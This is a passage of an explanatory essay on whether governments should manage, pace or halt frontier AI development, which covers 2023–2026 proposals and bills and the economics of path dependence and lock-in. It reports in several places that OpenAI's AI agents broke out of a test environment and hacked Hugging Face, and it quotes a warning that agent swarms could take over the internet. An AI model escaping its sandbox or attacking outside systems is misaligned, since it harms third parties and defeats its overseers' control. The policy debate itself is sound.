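# Path dependence and reversibility in deciding whether to manage or halt AI development

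## The choice between managing AI development and halting it

People disagree about whether governments should manage or halt the development of AI, a technology that its own makers call dangerous. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train AI models that grow more capable from month to month. Some researchers, legislators and campaigners want the law to stop this training, temporarily or permanently. Others, including the heads of several of these companies, want it to continue more slowly and under stricter rules. President Donald Trump and many of his allies oppose both approaches. The question became central to American politics in the second half of 2026, after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed in July that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

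### Terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts a huge body of text well. Later stages train the model to follow instructions, solve problems and work as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little direction. Legislators need a more precise definition than "most capable", and they tend to base it on the amount of computation used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), defines a frontier model as one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

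*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train AI models and to run finished models for users (inference). A law could stop training while still letting people use existing models.

Training sets the numbers in a model, called its *weights*. They fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model without paying to train it. Some companies publish their weights, while others guard them closely.

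*AI-assisted AI research* uses existing models to write code, run experiments and prepare the training of their successors. If models did all this without people, the result would be full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation builds the next. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of AI-assisted research. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Amodei thinks models cannot yet build their successors alone but could soon.

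A *halt* is any enforced stop to the training of more capable AI models. A *pause* is a halt intended to end on a set date or once stated conditions are met. *Pacing* slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. *Managing* lets development continue under rules, tests and safeguards, with or without pacing. People in the debate use these terms more loosely. For instance, an "indefinite pause" is a pause in the strict sense only if its advocates say what would end it.

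### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not do so voluntarily. The laboratories did not stop. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive, plan or attack computer systems in ways worth studying, so nobody could say what to do with the extra months.

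The institute's second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, calls for a prohibition with no end date on developing superintelligence, meaning AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, which is a single sentence. The prohibition would stay in force until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported doing so, but the statement names no body to judge whether either condition holds. Its target is also narrower than that of the 2023 letter, since a developer could keep training better models up to the threshold, wherever that turned out to be. The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern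 AI; five Nobel laureates; and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.

Amodei's September 2026 essay was the first detailed plan for pacing from the head of a leading company. The Hugging Face attack worried him as much as the speed of progress did. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that behaved as badly but was more capable could be able to take over the entire internet. First, his plan would have each frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access, close to an employee's, to check its safety practices, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance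 can be verified. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for its rivals.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined legislation. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News, in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), explains its five principles one by one:

- Developers would assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and would publish serious incidents.
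- Government bodies or accredited third parties would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, its internal use or its training.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, as in the September plan.
- After a large jump in capability, a developer would wait some 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.
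- Safety and security standards would rise with capability, and the authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that fell short.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day trial version of the waiting period and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone, and The Straits Times attributed the difference to commercial pressure.

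In the same essay Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But the rules he outlines would let a regulator stop the training of a particular model. Much of his disagreement with advocates of a halt is therefore about whether companies may train more capable models by default. He would allow it unless an authority finds a reason to forbid it, while a halt would bar everyone from doing so until someone has shown that it is safe.

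### The case for each course

Supporters of a halt start with what the AI companies admit. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the Statement, told the Associated Press that the companies themselves see a good chance that human life ends if they succeed in building superintelligence. He compared going ahead to Russian roulette. On this view, the Statement asks only for what other dangerous industries already accept, which is proof of safety first. The harm may also be permanent. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a former British minister, cites a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in the worst case. Senator Bernie Sanders argues that pacing development is not enough, comparing it to easing off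 the accelerator instead of braking when driving toward a cliff (*Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate).

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, came to the same position after first favouring narrow technical rules. He told a conference in November 2026 that companies had blocked such rules for years, leaving only blunter measures. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Hendrycks wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, while their engineers would make those models more reliable and help to patch critical infrastructure.

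David Krueger of the University of Montreal has tried to answer the usual objection to halting AI development, which is that nobody could enforce a halt. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), he argues that AI depends on chips, which are among the hardest objects in the world to make. Krueger and a team of researchers propose a "hardwired" pause, in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Smuggling or stealing these new chips would not help anyone build a better model. The team estimates that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of the training chips that already exist. Krueger's moratorium would be immediate, indefinite and international, but he says it would not require trusting China.

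Those who would pace AI development share much of the alarm about it but do not conclude that it should halt. Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully people build, test and guard the systems. His reasons against stopping are that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits for medicine and the fight against poverty are very large, and that he believes safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that safe AI is possible. He thinks gaining time has become worthwhile because researchers can learn what can go wrong from today's models, unlike those of 2023. An extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. People disagree about how much researchers would learn from a pause of any length.

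Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed pacing within days, as The Week reported in *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Executives do not always distinguish sharply between pacing and pausing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it, according to Hunt.

The first argument for neither managing nor halting AI development is rivalry with China. Trump called the catastrophe warnings "a hoax" and holds that whoever wins in AI wins outright. If so, a country that slows down alone would lose without removing any of the danger. Vice President JD Vance added that the companies don't need a new law to be careful, because they can stop if they think they are building Frankenstein. *National Review*'s editors, also quoted in The Week, suspected that the leading companies wanted regulation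 to protect themselves from newcomers.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Huang thinks developers make AI safe by working in the open, where others can check them. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, called the moratorium in the 2023 letter a terrible idea. He argued that only governments could enforce it, and that having governments pause technologies they do not understand is awful innovation policy. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who shared the stage with Hendrycks, objected that enforcement would require an "exhaustive surveillance state".

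*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case against drastic measures. They expect people to stay in control of AI, and they expect it to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new methods slowly. If they are right, measures designed to contain a superintelligence would make matters much worse by aggravating ordinary harms such as inequality. They want governments instead to reduce uncertainty and make society resilient to whatever goes wrong.

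### Where governments stand in December 2026

No federal law in the United States requires AI developers to halt or slow down. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, Musk and Huang, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title refers to artificial intelligence in general, which Trump had ordered agencies that day to call "super intelligence". According to the text quoted in the IANS report *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company commits to controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. The accord does not limit how fast anyone may train models. It has no legal force for now, though the signatories allow that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called it "morally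 binding", according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

In June, his administration nonetheless imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use, then rescinded the controls later that month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The controls applied to the use of finished models and did not restrict training.

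Three bills in Congress would go further than the accord. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison. The scope of the ban depends largely on how superintelligence is defined. The sponsors' summary describes it as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan the disempowerment of humanity. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the ability to accelerate AI research among the bill's criteria, and existing models already have that ability. Depending on how the criteria combine, the permanent ban could cover systems not much more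 capable than today's.

The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would manage AI development but also allow the government to halt it in some cases. Developers would undergo independent audits and report incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the section-by-section summary from Trahan's office, the developer could seek an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that states could keep stricter laws.

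The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents. The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and that the company offers to others. It excludes incidents during structured tests. Broadband Breakfast, in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), points out that the bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

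None of the three has passed. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Associated Press found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final law should include, although 64 per cent of Americans in its September poll thought AI was developing too fast.

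Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. A day later, the heads of two leading AI companies told the Security Council that they were willing to slow down and asked governments for global safety rules, according to Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). However, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

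### The two arguments

Two general arguments recur in this debate, and people on the same side do not always rely on the same one. Amodei's word "infeasible" is close to the argument from commitment, for example, but the reasons he gives are mostly about rivals and benefits. The *argument from commitment* is that AI development is too entrenched to stop and that society must therefore manage it:

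1. Societies have put money, institutions and daily habits behind AI development.
2. Because of these commitments, stopping would cost more than the people, companies and states involved will or can pay.
3. A policy fails if those who must carry it out will not or cannot bear its cost.
4. Rules, tests and safeguards can reduce the risks of AI while development continues.
5. Therefore society should manage AI development and should not try to halt it.

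The *argument from reversibility* is that society can lift a halt but cannot undo a catastrophe, and so should halt first:

1. Continued development of frontier AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody could undo that catastrophe.
3. Society could lift a halt later and resume development at a tolerable cost.
4. When nobody knows which of two courses is the mistake, and society could correct only one of the mistakes, it should risk that one.
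5. Therefore society should halt first, and resume if it learns that development is safe.

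## What path dependence is, and when it becomes lock-in

The argument from commitment depends on the claim that people have invested so much in AI development that they will not or cannot bear the cost of stopping it. Economists have argued since the 1980s about when claims like this are true of a technology. Most of their examples are more ordinary than AI, and the most famous is the layout of the typewriter keyboard.

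### Definitions

More than half of the world's railway routes use tracks 4 feet 8½ inches apart. The British engineer George Stephenson knew that width from the coal tramways near Newcastle, where horses pulled the carts. He kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for other early lines. The economic historian Douglas Puffert writes in *Path Dependence* (2008) that engineers have usually preferred a broader gauge. Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches. If they had won, most trains might run on wider tracks today.

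*Path dependence* is a process in which early events shape which outcomes people can reach later, and how difficult those outcomes are to reach. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, adds that the early events may be long past and may owe more to chance than to any systematic cause. *Lock-in* is path dependence so strong that people are unable or unwilling to do what leaving the path would require. North American railways avoided lock-in. They had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, but paid to convert to a single standard once long-distance traffic grew. Spain's railways remain locked in to a different gauge from France's because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

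A *sunk cost* is a past expense that no present decision can recover. It can keep old equipment in use for a while, since a firm that has already paid for a machine will run it as long as that is cheaper than buying and running a new one. This effect ends when the machine wears out. Yet Stephenson's railway gauge is still in use, though none of the track or rolling stock from his time is. Railways replace tracks and wheels at different times, and each new part has to fit the old ones. They have reason to keep the gauge because of what it would cost now to change everything at once, not because of what Victorian investors spent. Similarly, past spending on AI does not show that its development is locked in, unless it raises the future cost of stopping.

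Path dependence also differs from habit. People who do something only out of habit could do better by changing on their own, but a railway company that changed its gauge on its own would do worse, because its trains could no longer run on its neighbours' tracks.

Path dependence is incompatible with the idea that the same inventions win whatever happens along the way. Clocks, for instance, once ran in both directions. Florence cathedral has a clock from 1433 whose hand turns anticlockwise, and clockmakers settled on today's direction only after about 1550. Calling a technology locked in is therefore different from calling it inevitable, because it implies that history could have gone differently, even though the technology would be hard to change now.

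### Arthur's model

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how chance can determine which of two technologies prevails, even if every user chooses sensibly. In his model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, each needing to replace a worn-out machine with technology A or B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person chooses whichever offers the higher return at the time and keeps it.

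The model has *increasing returns*, meaning that each further adoption of an option makes it more attractive to the next adopter. One reason is that makers improve a technology as they gain experience with it. In a version with numbers, which Puffert gives, getting the technology one prefers is worth 2 and each earlier adopter adds 0.1. If *a* people have already adopted A and *b* people have adopted B, the payoffs are:

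| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter who prefers A | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
| Adopter who prefers B | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

An adopter who prefers B will still choose A if 8 + 0.1*a* is greater than 10 + 0.1*b*, which happens when A has over 20 more users than B. Suppose A has 80 users and B has 59. The adopter would get 16 from A and 15.9 from B, so they choose A. Likewise, an adopter who prefers A will choose B when B has over 20 more users than A.

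Until then, everyone follows their own taste. Since the two kinds of people arrive in random order, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. This is a random walk, and one technology is certain to get 21 ahead eventually, after an average of 441 arrivals (21 squared). From then on everyone picks the leader, so its lead grows with every arrival.

Small early accidents matter a great deal here. A and B start with equal chances, but if A gets 7 users ahead, its chance of winning rises to two in three. An economist who knew everyone's tastes and all the payoffs still could not predict the winner, because the outcome depends on the order in which people arrive. Merit improves the odds but does not guarantee a win. If the people who favor A preferred it by 4 instead of 2, they would hold out until B led by more than 40, and A would win about two times in three.

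This lock-in requires increasing returns. If payoffs stay constant, everyone follows their own taste and each technology ends up with about half the market. If payoffs fall with use, people move away from whichever technology is ahead. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the working paper behind the article, gives the example of hydroelectric power, where the remaining sites get worse as a country builds more dams. Even with increasing returns, the two technologies may share the market if experience eventually stops improving either technology.

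The cost of leaving the path grows over time. When A leads by 30, someone who prefers B will choose it if given a subsidy of just over 1. When A leads by 100, the subsidy has to be more than 8. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should support it at the start, because small subsidies have no effect later. He also recognized that governments often don't know at the start which technology will turn out better.

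### The QWERTY dispute

David offered the keyboard as a real case of this process. Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes spent years rearranging the keys from their original alphabetical order. The arms maker Remington took over the design in 1873 and finished what became the QWERTY layout. The United States had only about 5,000 such machines at the start of the 1880s. Other inventors soon found ways to avoid the jamming, and some of their typewriters had a more sensible keyboard, the "Ideal". Its home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words.

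QWERTY won anyway. David attributed this to touch typing, which instructors developed in the late 1880s on Remington machines. Offices bought QWERTY typewriters because trained typists knew them, and learners chose QWERTY because offices had the machines. Retraining a typist was expensive, while fitting a different keyboard to a typewriter was becoming cheap, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too. David thought competition had pushed the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". As evidence he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in 1932. According to the Navy, retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

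The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They showed that the experiments behind the most dramatic claims for Dvorak's keyboard were dubious, and they cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. The experiments they trusted suggested that retraining typists would never recover its cost. Donald Norman, an expert on ergonomics, estimated the advantage at about 10 per cent.

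Puffert, who reviewed the dispute, thinks Liebowitz and Margolis were right that switching keyboards would not be worth the cost. But he points out that they did not refute David's explanation of how QWERTY became the standard. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards, but did not show that any did so while the standard was being settled. If Puffert is right, events in the 1890s determined which keyboard we use, and typists today have no good reason to replace it.

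### Three degrees of path dependence

A technology can therefore owe its position to history without being a mistake that anyone should correct. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), distinguish three degrees:

- *First-degree*: an early choice has lasting effects, but the result is as good as any alternative. A person who once parted their hair on the left and still does has lost nothing.
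- *Second-degree*: the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. People may regret it, but changing is costly.
- *Third-degree*: a better path is known and available at a cost lower than its benefits, and people still fail to take it.

Path dependence is a reason to change course only if it is third-degree and the better path is still open. The second condition is needed because Liebowitz and Margolis also use "third-degree" for opportunities that people missed in the past. QWERTY is not third-degree, judging by the evidence about typing speeds.

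A case can move from one degree to another. A mistake that was not worth correcting may become worth correcting if people learn that the old choice does more harm than they thought, or if someone finds an easier way to switch. The degree depends on how the losses from switching compare with the losses from staying, so showing that switching would cause large losses is not enough. The argument from commitment has the same gap if it counts the losses from stopping AI development but not those from continuing.

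Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare, because people who can see a better path can usually make money by leading others to it. They use another of Arthur's examples, in which all adopters have the same tastes. Technology A pays the first adopter 10 and B pays only 4, but B's payoff rises three times as fast. Each adopter in turn chooses A, and after a hundred adopters the payoffs total 1,450, while B would have given them 1,750. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if a company owned B, it could sell it below cost to the first customers and recover the money from later ones. It could also afford to spend more on this than the owner of A. The choice of A is third-degree only if somebody knows that B is better but nobody finds a way to profit from that knowledge. If nobody knows, people still end up with A, but the case is second-degree at most.

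Their real-life example is the video recorder. Sony began selling its Betamax system in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. The rival VHS system, which used a larger cassette with a longer recording time, launched in America in 1977 and was outselling Betamax there within months. By 1983 Betamax had 12 per cent of the world market. Customers evidently cared about recording time, and Sony's early lead did not protect Betamax.

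David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, rejected the three degrees because he considered them of limited use to historians and misleading about policy. Puffert takes a middle position and describes a case that looks like third-degree path dependence, the small coal wagons on British railways. According to the historian Peter Scott, larger modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent. Everyone involved could see that the small wagons were inefficient, but the wagons stayed in service until after the Second World War.

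Collieries and other private firms owned many of the wagons, and regulations obliged the railways either to carry them at fixed rates or to pay the owners high compensation. A railway would also have saved little by replacing wagons until most of the old ones were gone. After the government nationalised both the railways and the mines, the old wagons soon disappeared. Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the system of ownership, so Liebowitz and Margolis could still argue that the remedy might not have been worth it. But much of the cost of replacing the wagons came from property rights and regulations, which a government can change, and very little came from engineering.

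### Light-water reactors

Losing a few per cent of typing speed matters little, but a 1990 study by the economist Robin Cowan examined a more serious case, nuclear power. Most civilian reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the reactor and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. In Puffert's summary, Cowan argued that the design came from nuclear submarines and was rushed into power stations during the Cold War because showing the world a peaceful use of nuclear technology mattered more politically than finding the most efficient reactor. Engineers then learned from each light-water reactor they built, which made the same design the rational choice for the next one.

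Cowan saw scientific and engineering reasons to believe that other designs might have been better if they had received as much development. This is very difficult to check, and Liebowitz and Margolis call such claims "hypothetical path dependence" because nobody can know what engineers would have learned from work they never did. Their example is the electric car, which some economists thought might have beaten the petrol car if manufacturers had developed it from 1900 onwards. Electric cars were clearly inferior when Liebowitz and Margolis wrote in 1995, but decades of investment in batteries have since made them serious competitors. This shows that a technology's poor performance may be due to neglect, though it does not prove that electric cars would have won a century earlier.

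Liebowitz and Margolis describe a later model of this problem by Cowan. In the model, a technology improves each time people try it, and they learn more about how good it can be. If each buyer picks whatever looks best at the time, nobody tests the alternatives enough to find out whether they are better. A government could in principle remedy this by paying for more trials, so Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the model would count as third-degree path dependence.

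Later writers disagree about how bad the choice of light water was. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) describes the alternatives it blocked as both safer and more economical, a stronger claim than Cowan's. By contrast, the *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* describes a survey whose respondents strongly favoured staying with light-water reactors but wanted simpler, passive safety systems, which rely on natural forces such as gravity more than on pumps. The survey led to an industry programme to develop improved light-water reactors. The respondents' preference is weak evidence that the original choice was right. By then the industry had long experience with light water and much less with anything else, so it might have preferred to stay even if another design would have been better with equal development.

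A technology may be locked in against its rivals even if a society could do without it. Cowan's study is about competition between reactor designs, and it does not show that a country with light-water reactors is unable to give up nuclear power. Germany had such reactors and has given it up. Arthur's model also covers only the choice between rivals, because everyone in it needs a machine and must buy A or B.

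### Institutions and momentum

Liebowitz and Margolis's argument relies on owners and investors to move people off bad paths. Laws and government agencies have no owners who can profit from replacing them. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) wrote that less is known about path dependence outside markets. The political scientist Paul Pierson argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that path dependence is especially common in politics.

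Pierson uses "path dependence" only for processes in which each step makes another step in the same direction more likely. Many scholars use the term more broadly, for any case in which the past affects the present. For example, a trade union that organises 40 per cent of its potential members is in a very different position if it used to organise 100 per cent than if it used to organise 10. The broader use also covers cases in which the past pushes events in the opposite direction, as when a policy provokes a backlash. To illustrate his narrower meaning, Pierson cites the political scientist Margaret Levi, who compares history to climbing a tree. A climber can move to another branch, and must do so if the first one dies, but usually stays on the branch where she started.

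He illustrates the importance of timing with an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The first draw raises one colour's share from a half to two thirds, while the hundredth changes it by less than one percentage point. Unlike Arthur's model, the urn can settle at any mixture of red and black, so a self-reinforcing process can end without a single winner.

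Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes the four features that, in Pierson's view, make politics prone to path dependence. Political action is usually collective, so it makes little sense to support a party or a reform that nobody else supports. Politics is also full of institutions, many of them designed to resist change. People who hold power can use it to change the rules in their favour. And politics is so complex and opaque that voters and officials may not notice that a policy is failing, or may not agree on why. The economic historian Douglass North made the related point that if a society's institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. They then have a reason to defend those institutions.

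The historian Thomas Hughes used the term *technological momentum* to describe how large technologies develop. Society can shape a new system relatively easily, but as the system grows, companies, engineers, regulators and customers come to depend on it, and it increasingly shapes society. *Technology lock-in accidents* applies the term to light-water reactors and gives commercial, institutional and regulatory reasons why they have been so difficult to displace. Hughes's idea differs from technological determinism because momentum builds gradually, and people can change a system's direction if they act early or push hard enough.

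### Collingridge's dilemma

Acting early has a drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments could control a new technology fairly easily, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. "By the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", he wrote (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that a technology's effects become visible only when people build it, use it on a large scale and organise their lives and businesses around it, which also makes it hard to change.

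The dilemma describes a tendency, which has exceptions. People sometimes foresee a harm correctly, and a government can sometimes remove an old technology quickly once it changes the rules, as the coal wagons show. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that the dilemma is a real one.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping many alternatives open, which he regarded as three descriptions of the same strategy. For nuclear power, it would have meant building several kinds of reactor on a small scale before ordering many of any one kind. The advice also applies to bans, since lawmakers pass them before knowing all their effects, and the agency that enforces a ban may become as hard to abolish as any other institution.

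Collingridge acknowledged that flexibility usually costs more. Building several kinds of reactor is more expensive than building one, and most designs will never be widely used. Whether the extra expense is worthwhile depends on how likely people are to learn something that would change their decision, and on how much harm a mistake would do if they could no longer correct it.

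## How far AI development is already locked in

The first premise of the argument from commitment, that societies have committed themselves to AI, is true. The second, that stopping would cost more than people will or can pay, depends on which activity would stop:

- *Use* of an existing frontier model takes only a few chips.
- *Training* a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the power to restrain AI.
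- *Research* into better methods takes skilled people and experiments of all sizes, and is hard to observe from outside.

The main proposals for a halt would stop the training of new models but leave existing ones in use. Evidence that people cannot give up AI therefore supports the argument only if dependence on existing models also makes it too hard to stop training new ones. Lock-in has six possible sources, and they differ in which of the three activities they make hard to stop.

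### Published knowledge and open weights

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and thousands of people may have copies. Barnett argues that even if a developer deleted an unreleased model, it could not prove to a rival country that every copy was gone, because training leaves copies on many chips.

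Open models are also close to the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best ones were four months behind the best closed models, and in October that they were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports that one of them, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes that Firefox users had not yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Users can remove the safeguards that developers build into such models, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out.

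To withdraw open models that have already been released, governments would have to search private computers around the world. Every computer owner would lose privacy, and each new release adds to the task. Published research methods are just as hard to withdraw. But if training stopped everywhere, open models would stay near the level they had reached. People with copies could still improve them somewhat by adapting them or letting them work on a problem for longer.

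Models that run only on a company's own servers are much easier to withdraw. After the US Commerce Department issued a letter restricting Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model was offline within a day. It had been on the market since Tuesday of the same week, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*.

### Chips and data centres

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the world was running AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It found that five American cloud companies owned 71 per cent of all AI compute, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

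Most of these chips do not train frontier models. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research, which includes training, and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The central estimates of five leading developers' compute add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents. If the other four split theirs as OpenAI did, research at all five used about 3 million, or roughly a fifth of the chips in operation.

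A halt to training would free those chips to run existing models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests enforcing a temporary pause this way, by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. Chipmakers would lose orders, and the chips' owners might earn less than they had hoped because the extra capacity could lower prices. These losses are growing. OpenAI's compute increased about 17-fold in two years, and the company has committed to spending some $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The money it has already spent, however, is a sunk cost.

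### Investors' money and economic growth

Fortune (2026) reported that the investment firm Apollo expected the largest cloud companies to make about $646 billion in capital investments in 2026. Economists disagree widely about how much American growth depends on this spending. Gizmodo lists estimates for 2025 that range from "basically zero", by the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, to 92 per cent of growth in the first half of the year, by Jason Furman of Harvard. Furman counted all information-processing equipment and software.

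Much of the disagreement is about imports. GDP measures domestic production, so a chip made in Taiwan adds to American investment but subtracts the same amount from net exports. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, adjusts for this. It estimates that AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, after a deduction of 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, makes no deduction for imports and attributes 44 to 50 per cent of growth in the year to the second quarter to technology investment. If American companies stopped buying chips, much of the loss would therefore fall on the countries that make them.

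These figures are also shares of growth, and investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If the cloud companies spent $646 billion every year from now on, their direct contribution to growth would fall to about zero even without a halt to AI development.

Share prices may matter more. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* estimates that if household wealth merely stopped rising, GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower. A crash would do more damage, first to shareholders, then to lenders, since technology companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and then to workers whose jobs depend on shareholders' spending. Some industries that compete with data centres for builders and computers would gain. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* describes data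 centres drawing builders away from other projects and computer prices rising at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent after decades of decline.

Investors stand to lose more as they commit more money to AI. Many are betting on better models, so a halt to training would hurt them even if people kept using the old ones. This is a source of lock-in for training, though investors would suffer similar losses if the next models fell short of their expectations.

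### Users and firms

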